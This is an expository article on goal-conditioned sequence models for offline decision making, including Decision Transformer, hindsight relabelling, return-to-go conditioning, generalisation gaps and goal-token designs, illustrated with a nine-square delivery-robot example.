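# Goal-Conditioned Sequence Models for Offline Decision Making: How a Specified Goal Steers an Agent and Where the Steering Is Reliable

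## What is a goal-conditioned sequence model?

A goal-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that picks an agent's next action based on the history of the episode so far and a specified goal. The goal may be a total reward, a target position, a picture of the desired result or a sentence such as "put the cup in the sink". The approach borrows from language models, which predict the next word of a text from the words before it, but it predicts the next action in a record of behaviour instead. Engineers train the network on recordings of robots, game-playing programs or people, many of them mediocre at the task. After training, a user supplies a goal and the model acts. One network can then serve many purposes, provided that changing the goal changes the behaviour as the user intended.

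### A grid with forty recordings

A delivery robot works on a three-by-three grid, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right. There is a charger at A3 and a parcel shelf at C3, and an episode ends when the robot reaches either. Each move has a *reward*, a number that scores it. The reward is −1 for every move, plus 10 for reaching the charger or 4 for reaching the shelf, so the final move has a reward of 9 at the charger and 3 at the shelf.

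A *trajectory* is one recorded episode: the observations (here, squares), actions and rewards in order. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and the *return-to-go* at any step is the sum from that step to the end. Suppose the robot's log holds forty trajectories, ten along each of these routes:

| Route | Squares | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to charger | B1, B2, A2, A3 | up, left, up | 7 |
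| Direct to shelf | B1, B2, C2, C3 | up, right, up | 1 |
| Detour to charger | B1, C1, C2, B2, A2, A3 | right, up, left, left, up | 5 |
| Across to shelf | A1, A2, B2, C2, C3 | up, right, right, up | 0 |

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the log, and it is often a mixture of policies, such as those of several operators with different tasks and levels of skill.

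*Offline learning* means learning a policy from such a fixed log alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent alternates between acting and learning from the results. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this trial and error is often too expensive, as in robotics and education, or too dangerous, as in driving and healthcare. In offline learning, the policy runs in the environment only after training is over. This is a limitation even in the nine-square example, because no recording enters B3 and the robot cannot go there during training to find out what happens.

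### Imitation, with and without a goal

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. This works well when every recording comes from a competent operator doing the same task, but the forty trajectories don't fit that description. At B2, twenty of them turn left and twenty turn right, so an accurate imitator turns each way half the time, which doesn't help anyone who wants the robot charged.

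The result can be worse if the action is a steering angle and training minimises squared error, because the best single prediction is then the average of left and right, which is straight ahead into B3. Once there, the robot has no recordings to go by. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, called covariate shift, in which small errors accumulate during a run and carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations rarely or never contained, where further errors become more likely.

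One remedy is to throw away the recordings with low returns and imitate the rest. Keeping the best quarter of the log leaves only the direct trips to the charger. A robot trained on these trips charges itself reliably but doesn't learn to go to the shelf.

The other remedy is to keep everything and add the goal to the input. Write $h$ for the history, $g$ for the goal and $a$ for the recorded action. Training then minimises the average of

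$$-\log \pi(a \mid h, g)$$

over the log, which is the plain imitation loss with $g$ added. At B2, every trajectory that ended at the charger turned left and every trajectory that ended at the shelf turned right, so the conflict disappears. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, state the underlying idea compactly: experience that is poor for one task may be optimal for another.

Conditioning on a goal separates recordings made for different purposes, but recordings with the same goal can still take different actions. At B1 with the charger as goal, ten recordings go up and ten go right. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, gives the example of two equally long paths around an obstacle in a video game. The network learns a 50% chance of going left at the fork and assigns high probabilities to the actions that follow. Such a split is harmful only if the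 network can't represent the two options separately and outputs their average instead. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), which trained goal-conditioned policies on recordings of people playing freely with a remote-controlled robot, encountered the same problem because many different action sequences joined the same pair of states. On a suite of goal-reaching tasks, Emmons and colleagues found that predicting a separate probability for each of a set of discrete actions worked at least as well as predicting a single bell curve, and often better.

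### Hindsight relabelling

All this assumes that each recorded trajectory comes with a goal. Most logs do not state what the operator was trying to do, and the operator may not have achieved it. *Hindsight relabelling* avoids both problems by labelling each trajectory with the outcome it reached, as if that had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) gives the example of an ice hockey shot that misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

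Take the detour to the charger, and suppose the operator had been aiming for the shelf all along. Its five moves yield five training examples with the final square as goal, and five more with return-to-go as goal. (The history also contains the earlier actions and rewards, left out here for space.)

| History | Goal as a later state | Goal as return-to-go | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | A3 | 5 | right |
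| B1, C1 | A3 | 6 | up |
| B1, C1, C2 | A3 | 7 | left |
| B1, C1, C2, B2 | A3 | 8 | left |
| B1, C1, C2, B2, A2 | A3 | 9 | up |

Any later square can serve as the goal, not only the final one. The robot moved right at B1 and later stood on B2, so (B1, B2, right) is also a valid example. Six squares make fifteen pairs of an earlier and a later square, so this short episode gives fifteen examples. The number of examples grows quadratically with the episode's length, and Schmidhuber estimates that one trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million.

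Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent chooses but not how the world responds. For example, a move right from B1 lands on C1 whatever the operator's goal was. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still relies on this premise.

The relabelled example is a good demonstration only in a weak sense, though, because the first row of the table teaches the robot to reach the charger by a route two moves longer than necessary. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) count behaviour as optimal if the agent is at the goal when time runs out, and they note that the argument fails if the aim is to arrive as fast as possible. Their policy therefore also receives the number of steps remaining. In the grid, this distinguishes the two routes from B1, since "A3 in three steps" means moving up and "A3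 in five steps" means moving right. Return-to-go distinguishes them without the extra input, because every wasted move lowers the return by one point. At B1, a request for 7 matches only the direct trips and a request for 5 only the detours. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) note in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a bad trajectory is optimal supervision for matching its own reward, though not for maximising reward.

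### From 1993 to 2021

Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for agents whose goals keep changing, and Ghosh and colleagues credit her with first showing that experience gathered under one goal can serve another. Andrychowicz and colleagues brought this idea, known as relabelling, into deep learning in 2017. In one of their tests, an agent had to flip the bits of a string, one at a time, to match a target string. A standard deep learning agent solved this for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling solved it for up to 50. Kaelbling's method and Andrychowicz's both still learned to predict future reward.

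In December 2019 several groups dropped that prediction. Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which the network takes the desired reward and the time allowed for it as inputs. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues used target states as the goals and called their method goal-conditioned supervised learning, while Kumar and colleagues used returns. These methods were mostly not yet offline, because Srivastava's and Ghosh's agents kept collecting new episodes with their latest policy and training on them.

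Offline sequence modelling began with two papers in June 2021. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, fed returns-to-go, states and actions into a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and trained it to predict the actions in a fixed dataset. To illustrate the method, they trained a model on random walks through a small graph, with no expert demonstrations. When they had it generate the highest possible returns, it produced shortest paths. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts future states and rewards as well as actions and searches the predicted futures for a good one. To make it reach a particular state, they put that state at the front of the sequence.

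Emmons and colleagues named the family "RL via supervised learning" later that year. They found that a plain two-layer network that received only the current state and the goal was competitive with the sequence models in every group of tasks they tried, which weakened the case for the transformer. "Goal-conditioned imitation" is therefore the safer name for the whole family, because its members share a training recipe but vary in architecture.

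The main alternative is value-based learning. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows a state or an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Temporal-difference learning* trains this estimate partly on itself: as Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, explain, the target for the current step is the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. Information thereby passes between trajectories. Once the estimate for A2 has risen because some episodes went from there to the charger, the estimate for A1 rises too, because other episodes went from A1 to A2. Goal-conditioned imitation has no such mechanism built in, and how far it can join pieces of different trajectories without one (*stitching*) is a matter of dispute. What it gains is stability. Its training targets are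 recorded actions, which stay put, whereas value estimates chase a moving target and, in the offline setting, can go badly wrong outside the data. Srivastava and colleagues describe the two approaches as mirror images, with the return as output in one and as input in the other. (The similarly named method of *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is something else again: there the user changes the rule that computes the reward, where a return-to-go changes only the amount requested.)

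### Four ways a request can leave the data

Srivastava and colleagues also built a toy world with only three possible trajectories. Everything an agent can learn there fits into a four-row lookup table, where each row gives the action for a particular state, desired return and number of steps. A table has no row for a request that never occurred, and in any realistic problem most requests have no row. People train a network instead because it may fill these gaps sensibly. In the paper's example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit. Only some gaps can be filled this way, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

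The goal value itself may be absent from the training data. No recording from B1 returned more than 7, so a request for 12 exceeds anything in the log, and in this case anything the grid allows. The robot could easily go to square B3, but no training example has that goal either. Kumar and colleagues hoped that policies would generalise to larger returns than those in the data, and Schmidhuber suggested commanding more reward in less time than ever before. When Srivastava and colleagues tested their agents, however, they capped the requested return at an estimate of the achievable maximum. They also warned that the finished agent might not reliably obey a request for a low return, because they trained on only the best episodes so far.

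A start and a goal may each appear in the data but never in the same trajectory. Ten recordings start at A1, and twenty end at A3, two squares above it. The log also contains both moves needed to get from A1 to A3, one in the trips across to the shelf and the other in the trips to the charger. Yet no single trajectory visits both squares, so relabelling never produces an example with A1 in the history and A3 as the goal. Benchmark designers create this situation on purpose. Emmons and colleagues describe a simulated kitchen dataset in which a robot arm performs various subtasks but never the whole required series in one recording.

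The scene can also change while the start, the goal and the wording of the request stay the same. For example, someone may have left a crate on B2, repainted the floor or moved the camera. This is covariate shift again, but the robot's own errors did not cause it, and stating the goal more clearly does not fix it.

The remaining case, and the easiest to overlook, is a familiar scene with an instruction that is unfamiliar in that scene. Suppose a parcel lay beside the robot at the start of every recorded trip from B1 to the shelf, but not at the start of the trips to the charger. A user now puts a parcel there and writes "go to the charger". The log contains twenty demonstrations of that trip, but none that pairs this instruction with a parcel. A network that had learned to predict the turn at B2 from the parcel, ignoring the instruction, would have matched the recorded turns just as well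 as one that used the instruction.

A single request can combine several of these, and broad statements about generalisation often fail to distinguish them. Gammelli and colleagues write that a goal-conditioned policy is likely to generalise better to "novel tasks or unseen goal states" than a policy without a goal input. That may well be true on average, but the robot's owner can't use it to decide which requests to trust. A network with robust image features can handle a repainted floor but fail to get the robot from A1 to A3. Even if it can make that trip, it may still drive the robot to the shelf whenever it detects a parcel. Reliability has to be judged separately for each of the four, with tests that change only that one and hold the other three fixed.

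## How does the agent turn its history and a target into the next action?

How a network responds to an unfamiliar goal depends partly on the path the goal takes through it. The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, which uses return-to-go as its goal, is the natural starting point because many later designs change only one part of it. States, images and instructions can replace the return as the goal, though each brings its own complications.

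### From a recording to a row of tokens

For every step $t$ of a recorded trajectory, the Decision Transformer receives first the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, then the state $s_t$ and then the action $a_t$. The three entries for the next step follow, and so on up to the last step $T$. The return-to-go adds up the rewards from step $t$ to the end:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

The order matters because the network predicts each action from what comes before it. In a plain log, each reward follows the action that earned it, so only past rewards come before an action. Return-to-go puts the outcome before the action, so the prediction can depend on it.

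A transformer operates on vectors of equal length, called tokens. Separate linear layers convert returns, states and actions into tokens, which have 128 entries in the experiments on simulated walking and hopping robots. For Atari video games, a convolutional network first compresses the screen images. The network then adds a learned vector for the time step to each token. The three tokens of one step share the same time vector, whereas a language model gives every word its own position.

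Attention layers then mix the tokens. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the new content of token $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The restriction $j \le i$ makes the attention *causal*: no token can draw on anything to its right. Without it, the network could read off $a_t$ from the very next position when it is supposed to predict it. With it, one pass over a stretch of $K$ steps yields $K$ honest predictions at once.

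The model's input is the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used $K = 20$ for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari. The model for the robots is small compared with language models, with three layers and one attention head per layer.

The output at each state token passes through a last layer that gives a predicted action $\hat a_i$. For continuous actions such as motor torques, training minimises the squared error over the window,

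$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=t-K+1}^{t} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert^2, \qquad \hat a_i = \pi_\theta\big(\hat R_{t-K+1:i},\; s_{t-K+1:i},\; a_{t-K+1:i-1}\big)$$

and for discrete actions it minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded one. No term in this loss measures whether an agent that asks for a return gets it. The network learns which actions accompanied which returns in the log, and all steering at run time rests on that association. Ideally the outcome is a family of policies with one member for each target return, as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) puts it, but whether each member delivers its return is a matter for experiment.

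### The loop at run time

A recorded trajectory has a future to add up. A running agent doesn't, so the user has to supply the first return-to-go. For the hopping robot Chen and colleagues chose 3,600, based on what an expert achieves, and for two of the Atari games they asked for about five times the best return in the data. The following loop then repeats until the episode ends:

1. Feed in the window, which ends with the current return-to-go and state, and take the predicted action.
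2. Execute the action and observe the reward $r_t$ and the next state.
3. Subtract the reward from the target: $\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$.
4. Append the action, the new return-to-go and the new state, and drop the oldest step once the window is full.

The delivery robot starts at B1 with a target of 7, which is the total reward of the direct trip to the charger in the log. It moves up for a reward of −1, so the target becomes 7 − (−1) = 8. It then moves left, again for −1, and the target becomes 9. Just before the third action, the input is 7, B1, up, 8, B2, left, 9, A2, as in the ten recordings of that trip. The final move up has a reward of 9 and brings the target to 0.

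Now suppose the robot hits a chair leg on its first move and loses six extra points, so this move scores −7. The table gives the return-to-go at each square for the smooth trip and two trips with the bump, assuming the robot turns left at B2 every time.

| Square | Target 7, no bump | Target 7, bump | Target 1, bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| B2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| A2 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| A3 (end) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

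With a target of 7, the bump raises the return-to-go at B2 to 14, and the log contains none above 9. The network has to extrapolate, and the training loss does not constrain its output there. If the output varies smoothly, the robot is likely to turn left, because 14 is closer to the 8 that accompanied left turns at B2 than to the 2 that accompanied right turns. Even if it turns left, it finishes 6 points short of its target.

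In the last column, the robot starts at B1 with a target of 1, which corresponds to the trip to the shelf. After the bump, the return-to-go at B2 is 8, which always appears with a left turn in the log. The robot therefore heads for the charger and collects −7 − 1 + 9 = 1, exactly the return the user requested. The subtraction works as feedback because a loss raises the return-to-go, and a higher return-to-go can lead to higher-reward behaviour. This helps a user who cares about the total return, but a user who chose 1 to send the robot to the shelf gets the wrong destination.

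In tasks that give a reward at every step, the return-to-go shrinks too slowly when the agent underperforms. A return of 3,600 over 1,000 steps requires an average of 3.6 points per step. If the agent earns only 2 points per step for the first hundred steps, the return-to-go is still 3,400, and the agent must average almost 3.8 over the remaining 900. The further it falls behind, the less its situation resembles anything in the recorded data.

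### What the history adds

One reason to keep a window of past steps is that a single observation may leave something out, such as the speed of an object in a still image. Janner and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid with their Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states as well as actions. When the model received the full state, a version limited to one past step predicted the future about as well as the unrestricted version. The longer history mattered more when they hid each entry of the state with 50% probability.

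The window also contains the agent's recent path. In the grid, all forty recordings pass through B2. The ten that arrive from C2 all turn left, and the ten that arrive from A2 all turn right. The return-to-go determines the turn only for the twenty that arrive from B1. This memory helps an agent finish what it has started, but it also means that in half of the log, the previous square is enough to predict the action without the goal.

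Networks readily exploit such regularities. In the Trajectory Transformer, Janner and colleagues found that action predictions attended more to past actions than to past states. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the harmful version the "copycat problem". Since an expert's next action usually resembles the last one, an imitator that sees the past can score well in training by repeating the previous action. Policies trained on observation histories produced actions that were easier to predict from previous actions alone, and policies that copied in this way tended to perform worse when they had to act.

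A third possible use of history is to identify which of the many policies in the log produced the recent actions, so that the transformer can continue in the same style. Chen and colleagues proposed this to explain their results on Atari games, which they scored so that 100 matches a human gamer. Lengthening the window from $K = 1$ to $K = 30$ steps raised the score from 2 to 95 on Pong and from 74 to 268 on Breakout, while Qbert barely changed and Seaquest stayed below 3. The gains are surprising because each Atari state already includes several consecutive frames, which are normally enough for reinforcement learning. They also allow that a longer window may simply improve training. On the simulated robots, windows of 5, 20 and 100 steps gave similar results, so a longer window does not help on every task.

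If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem at run time, when the actions in the window are the agent's own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without the expert's knowledge, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is 1/2.

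In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. An onlooker who watches the expert should update by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

When an agent chooses $a$ without access to $\theta$, its choice is no evidence about $\theta$, so it has to delete the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$. A sequence model that simply conditions on its past keeps this factor. By the same logic, a Decision Transformer that makes one clumsy move may then assign more probability to the actions of a clumsy operator, and so continue to act clumsily. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion does not arise if the state contains everything relevant and the expert follows one fixed policy, and that it shrinks when the observations are rich enough to identify the task. A log that pools operators of different skill does not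 meet the fixed-policy condition.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) varies how much history the agent uses during the run. The agent keeps a long history when the trajectory so far has been good and a short one when it has been poor. After a bad start, it can switch to a better course because the shorter history leaves out the bad start.

### How much of this needs a transformer?

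Emmons and colleagues used a network with two layers of 1,024 units each that takes no history as input. They compared it with the Decision Transformer on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. On the simulated walking and hopping robots, the network averaged 54.7 when its goal was the average future reward, and the transformer averaged 57.0.

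In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, the transformer scored 19.8 and the small network 25.6 when given a reward goal. The same small network scored 53.5 when given the target location as its goal, so changing the goal raised the score far more than changing the architecture did. This improvement assumes that the user knows the reward stands for reaching that location.

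Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore comes from conditioning on a suitable goal, although history can help in other tasks, as the Pong result shows. Emmons and colleagues still had to tune the simple design's network width and regularisation for each group of tasks, and the error on held-out recordings didn't reliably predict which settings would perform best.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, removed the goal as well. They trained a small feed-forward network to imitate only the best tenth of the trajectories. On nine D4RL datasets in which each trajectory's entire return arrives at the last step, the network averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. It scored higher on seven of the nine, with half the parameters and a third of the training time.

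The imitator's average lead is less impressive than its count of wins, because most of it comes from a single dataset on which the imitator led by 22 points. Without that dataset, the averages differ by less than half a point. Even a tie counts against the more complicated method, though. Omori and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment. Without return tokens, a Decision Transformer in a fully observed task should behave like plain imitation. If the task gives all its reward at the end, restoring the tokens only labels each trajectory as good or bad, which the filter already does. The run-time loop also leaves the target unchanged until the episode ends, because there is no earlier reward to subtract.

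The transformer did benefit from the poorer recordings, since its score fell to 72.9 when Omori and colleagues trained it on the filtered tenth alone. The comparison also tests only how well the methods achieve high scores. A filtered imitator is no substitute when the purpose is to steer the agent, as with the robot that learned only the trips to the charger.

### Are the old targets redundant?

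The Decision Transformer's window contains every past return-to-go as well as the current one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the past ones are unnecessary. The difference between two neighbouring return tokens is the reward earned between them, $\hat R_i - \hat R_{i+1} = r_i$. A window of return tokens is thus equivalent to the latest return-to-go plus a list of past rewards, so the past returns-to-go are useful only if past rewards help to choose an action.

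If the current state is fully visible, they don't. If part of it is hidden, an agent can summarise its history as a *belief state* $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the standard update is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ and $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ there. Observations and actions enter this formula but rewards do not. Since the belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the decision, the policy needs only the latest return-to-go, along with the observations and actions.

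Their Decoupled Decision Transformer implements this. The attention layers process only observations and actions, which shortens the input from $3K$ to $2K$ tokens and cuts the number of token pairs to compare by more than half. The latest return-to-go enters after the last attention layer, through *adaptive layer normalization*. Ordinary layer normalization rescales a vector $x$ to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies and shifts its entries by learned constants. In the adaptive version, the multipliers and shifts depend on the target:

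$$\gamma(\hat R_t) \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta(\hat R_t)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A single linear layer computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from one number. The attention layers summarise the history, and the target adjusts that summary just before the model outputs an action. One drawback is that the target can't influence which parts of the history the attention layers pick out.

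Wang and colleagues tested the design on nine D4RL datasets from three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a half-competent policy, "medium-replay" data from the training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data from an even mix of half-competent and expert trajectories. They also tested an ordinary Decision Transformer with a mask that hides all but the latest return token. Averaged over the three robots, the scores are:

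| Data | Decision Transformer | Old return tokens masked | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 62.1 | 62.2 | 69.3 |
| Medium | 61.7 | 62.1 | 73.7 |
| Medium-expert | 101.2 | 101.7 | 104.9 |
| All nine | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

The middle column shows that hiding the old targets doesn't lower the score, which supports the claim that they are redundant. But it barely raises the score either, so the old targets can't have done much harm, and most of the 7.6-point improvement must come from the new route by which the latest target enters. Wang and colleagues also conclude that masking is not enough without an effective conditioning module. Nearly half of the total gain comes from one dataset, the hopping robot with medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Adding a second layer to the module that computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ lowered that score to 90.3. On the puzzle game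 2048, which has discrete actions, much randomness and rare rewards, all three versions scored 0.93.

After the bump in the grid, the full Decision Transformer receives the target 1 followed by 8, a jump that appears in no recording. The decoupled version drops the old target and receives only the 8, together with the squares and the move, which exactly matches the recordings of direct trips to the charger. Dropping old targets can therefore keep the input like the recordings after an unexpected event.

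The argument can fail if the robot has no touch sensor and observes only its square. The reward of −7 from the bump is then the only sign of a chair between B1 and B2, and an agent that has to come back the same way would benefit from remembering it. The formula for the belief state leaves rewards out because the standard setting treats observations as the agent's only evidence about the hidden state. When rewards provide information that the observations don't, past return tokens are useful. Wang and colleagues would handle this case by adding the reward to the observation rather than using a separate token. They also concede that reward tokens may help a network learn even when they are redundant in theory, for example when two states look almost alike but earn very different rewards.

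If a person changes the instruction partway through an episode for reasons the model can't observe, earlier instructions may contain information that the latest one lacks. Wang and colleagues say that their design no longer applies in that case. Earlier goals add no information when the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, or when it is a return-to-go, which is calculated from the first target and the rewards received since.

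### Predicting whole trajectories instead

The models so far map history and target directly to one action. The Trajectory Transformer instead generates possible futures and acts on a good one. It divides every state reading, action dimension and reward into discrete bins and predicts them one at a time. A robot with 17 state readings and 6 motors therefore needs 24 tokens per step, compared with 3 for the Decision Transformer. To choose an action, the model runs a beam search, which extends several candidate futures in parallel and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent executes the first action of the highest-scoring future, then searches again. Here the model predicts return-to-go instead of receiving it as a target from the user. The method averaged 78.9 on the D4RL robots, against 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, but a single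 decision could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most physical systems in real time.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that a plan should not be generated in time order, because the present decision depends on where the agent wants to end up. Their model, Diffuser, starts from an array of random noise with one column per time step and refines all the columns together until they form a plausible trajectory. To make the plan reach a given state, the user fixes the first and last columns, and the model fills in the middle, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. To make the plan earn more reward, the user adds a separately trained network that predicts the return of the partly refined plan. The gradient of that prediction shifts each refinement towards a higher predicted return.

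Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, bring the target back as an input. Their Decision Diffuser generates future states only, and a second network infers the action that leads from the current state to the next one. At each refinement the model estimates the noise to remove twice, once with the target $y$ and once without it ($\varnothing$), and combines the two estimates:

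$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(x, y) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket isolates the effect of the target, and a value of $\omega$ above 1 amplifies it. The user can therefore choose how strongly the goal influences the model, which the Decision Transformer does not allow. Ajay and colleagues adopted this method because conditioning on returns without it also reproduced the mediocre behaviour in the data.

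However, stronger steering during generation is not always better. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that generating plans without guidance and then selecting among them can work better than guiding their generation. Such a planner uses the preference for high reward only to choose among finished plans.

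## What can serve as a goal token, and where does it enter the transformer?

A return-to-go of 7 sends the delivery robot to the charger only because no logged trip to the shelf has a return that high. If trips to both destinations had the same return, the same number would match either one. Other goals can specify the destination, places to avoid, or how the robot travels. Each kind of goal leaves part of the robot's behavior unspecified and needs its own source of training labels.

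| Goal | Source of the training label | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Sum of the recorded rewards | Which outcome earns the reward |
| Target state | A later state in the same recording | The route, and often the arrival time |
| Regions to avoid | Boxes drawn afterwards and checked against the recorded path | The destination |
| Image of the desired scene | A later camera frame | The motion that leads there, and which details of the picture matter |
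| Instruction | A person's description of the recording | The grip, the path and the exact final arrangement |
| Speed or quality | The episode's length, or a person's score | The task |

Software can compute returns, target states, regions to avoid and image goals from the recordings alone. Instructions and quality scores usually require people to watch the recordings, which costs money and adds human error to the labels.

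A goal can also specify too much. A full target state for a robot arm includes every joint angle, and an image includes the lighting, even if the user only wants a cup in the sink. Instructions tend to specify too little. "Open the fridge door", for example, does not determine how the arm should grasp the handle (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). More detailed wording can help. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the π0.7 robot model (*π0.7*, 2026) describes a robot that only partly completed the job when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

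### A target position at every step

The simplest way to add a target state to a Decision Transformer is to attach it to the state the model already receives. *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated Franka Panda robot arm. At each step, it joins the observation $o_t$, the desired goal $g_d$ and the achieved goal $g_a$ into one state vector. When the task is to push a cube, the desired goal is the cube's target position and the achieved goal is its current position, so the network can infer the remaining distance without a separate measure of progress. Because every state token includes the desired goal, the goal is always close in the sequence to the action the network has to predict.

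The model still has a return token, which Gajewski and colleagues set to 0 at run time. In the sparse-reward version, each step scores −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 afterwards, so a return of 0 would require success from the first step. If the model follows the usual run-time loop, each unsuccessful step then raises the return-to-go by 1, to values above 0 that no recording can contain. The arm still reached its goals in 95% to 100% of episodes, so evidently the position goal was the main influence on its behavior and the unusual return values barely hurt its performance.

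Gajewski and colleagues trained the model on a million steps from expert agents. Plain imitation of the same data came within four percentage points on every task:

| Task (rewards) | Goal-conditioned transformer | Imitation | Online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push (dense) | 99.5% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Pick and place (dense) | 98.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Push (sparse) | 95.0% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Pick and place (sparse) | 97.8% | 94.9% | 77.0% |

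The transformer's large lead over the online learner in the last row is less impressive because the transformer trained on recordings of agents that had already finished learning, while the online learner had a million steps of its own trial and error.

The return token may matter more when the data are mixed. With three quarters of the expert data replaced by random movements, the transformer still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the harder tasks. A random episode can have the same desired position as an expert one, and its low return could then help the model tell them apart. Gajewski and colleagues did not test the model without the return token, so this explanation is a guess.

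### Regions to avoid, as a prefix

Attaching the goal to the state fixes its length. A user who wants to add a third region to avoid would need a longer state vector, and hence a new network. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies*, instead put the goal in a prefix, a row of tokens before the trajectory. Their Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer receives

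$$p = (z,\; i_b,\; b_1, \ldots, b_n,\; i_g,\; g,\; e)$$

where $g$ is the target state and each $b_j$ is a box to avoid, described by a lower and an upper bound in every dimension of the state. The tokens $i_b$, $i_g$ and $e$ mark where the boxes start, where the goal starts and where the prefix ends. The token $z$ is 1 if the trajectory stays outside all the boxes and 0 otherwise. The model uses no rewards or returns, and at run time $z$ is always 1.

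The training data come from a purely random policy, so the labels have to be added in hindsight. The last state of each trajectory becomes its goal, and randomly placed boxes become its regions to avoid. Software then checks whether the path entered any of the boxes. Suppose the delivery robot's direct trip to the charger is given a box around C1. The trip never enters C1, so $z = 1$. A second copy of the trip is given new boxes until the label flips. A box around B2, for example, gives $z = 0$. The two copies contain identical movements, so the network cannot treat $z$ as a property of the movements alone. The detour passes through C1, so a request for "A3, avoid C1, $z=1$" matches only the direct trips.

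The network learns little about avoiding obstacles from boxes far from the path. For a simulated robot arm, Li and Zitnik therefore placed boxes inside the bends of each recorded path, so that the arm seemed to have gone around them, and this improved the results. They also trained the network to predict at each step whether the arm is inside a box.

The network may give a prefix too little attention. To counter this, Li and Zitnik added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every prompt token before the scores become weights. This multiplies each prompt token's weight relative to the other tokens by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 for the value of 2 they chose for the arm. The change noticeably improved goal-reaching and did not make avoidance worse.

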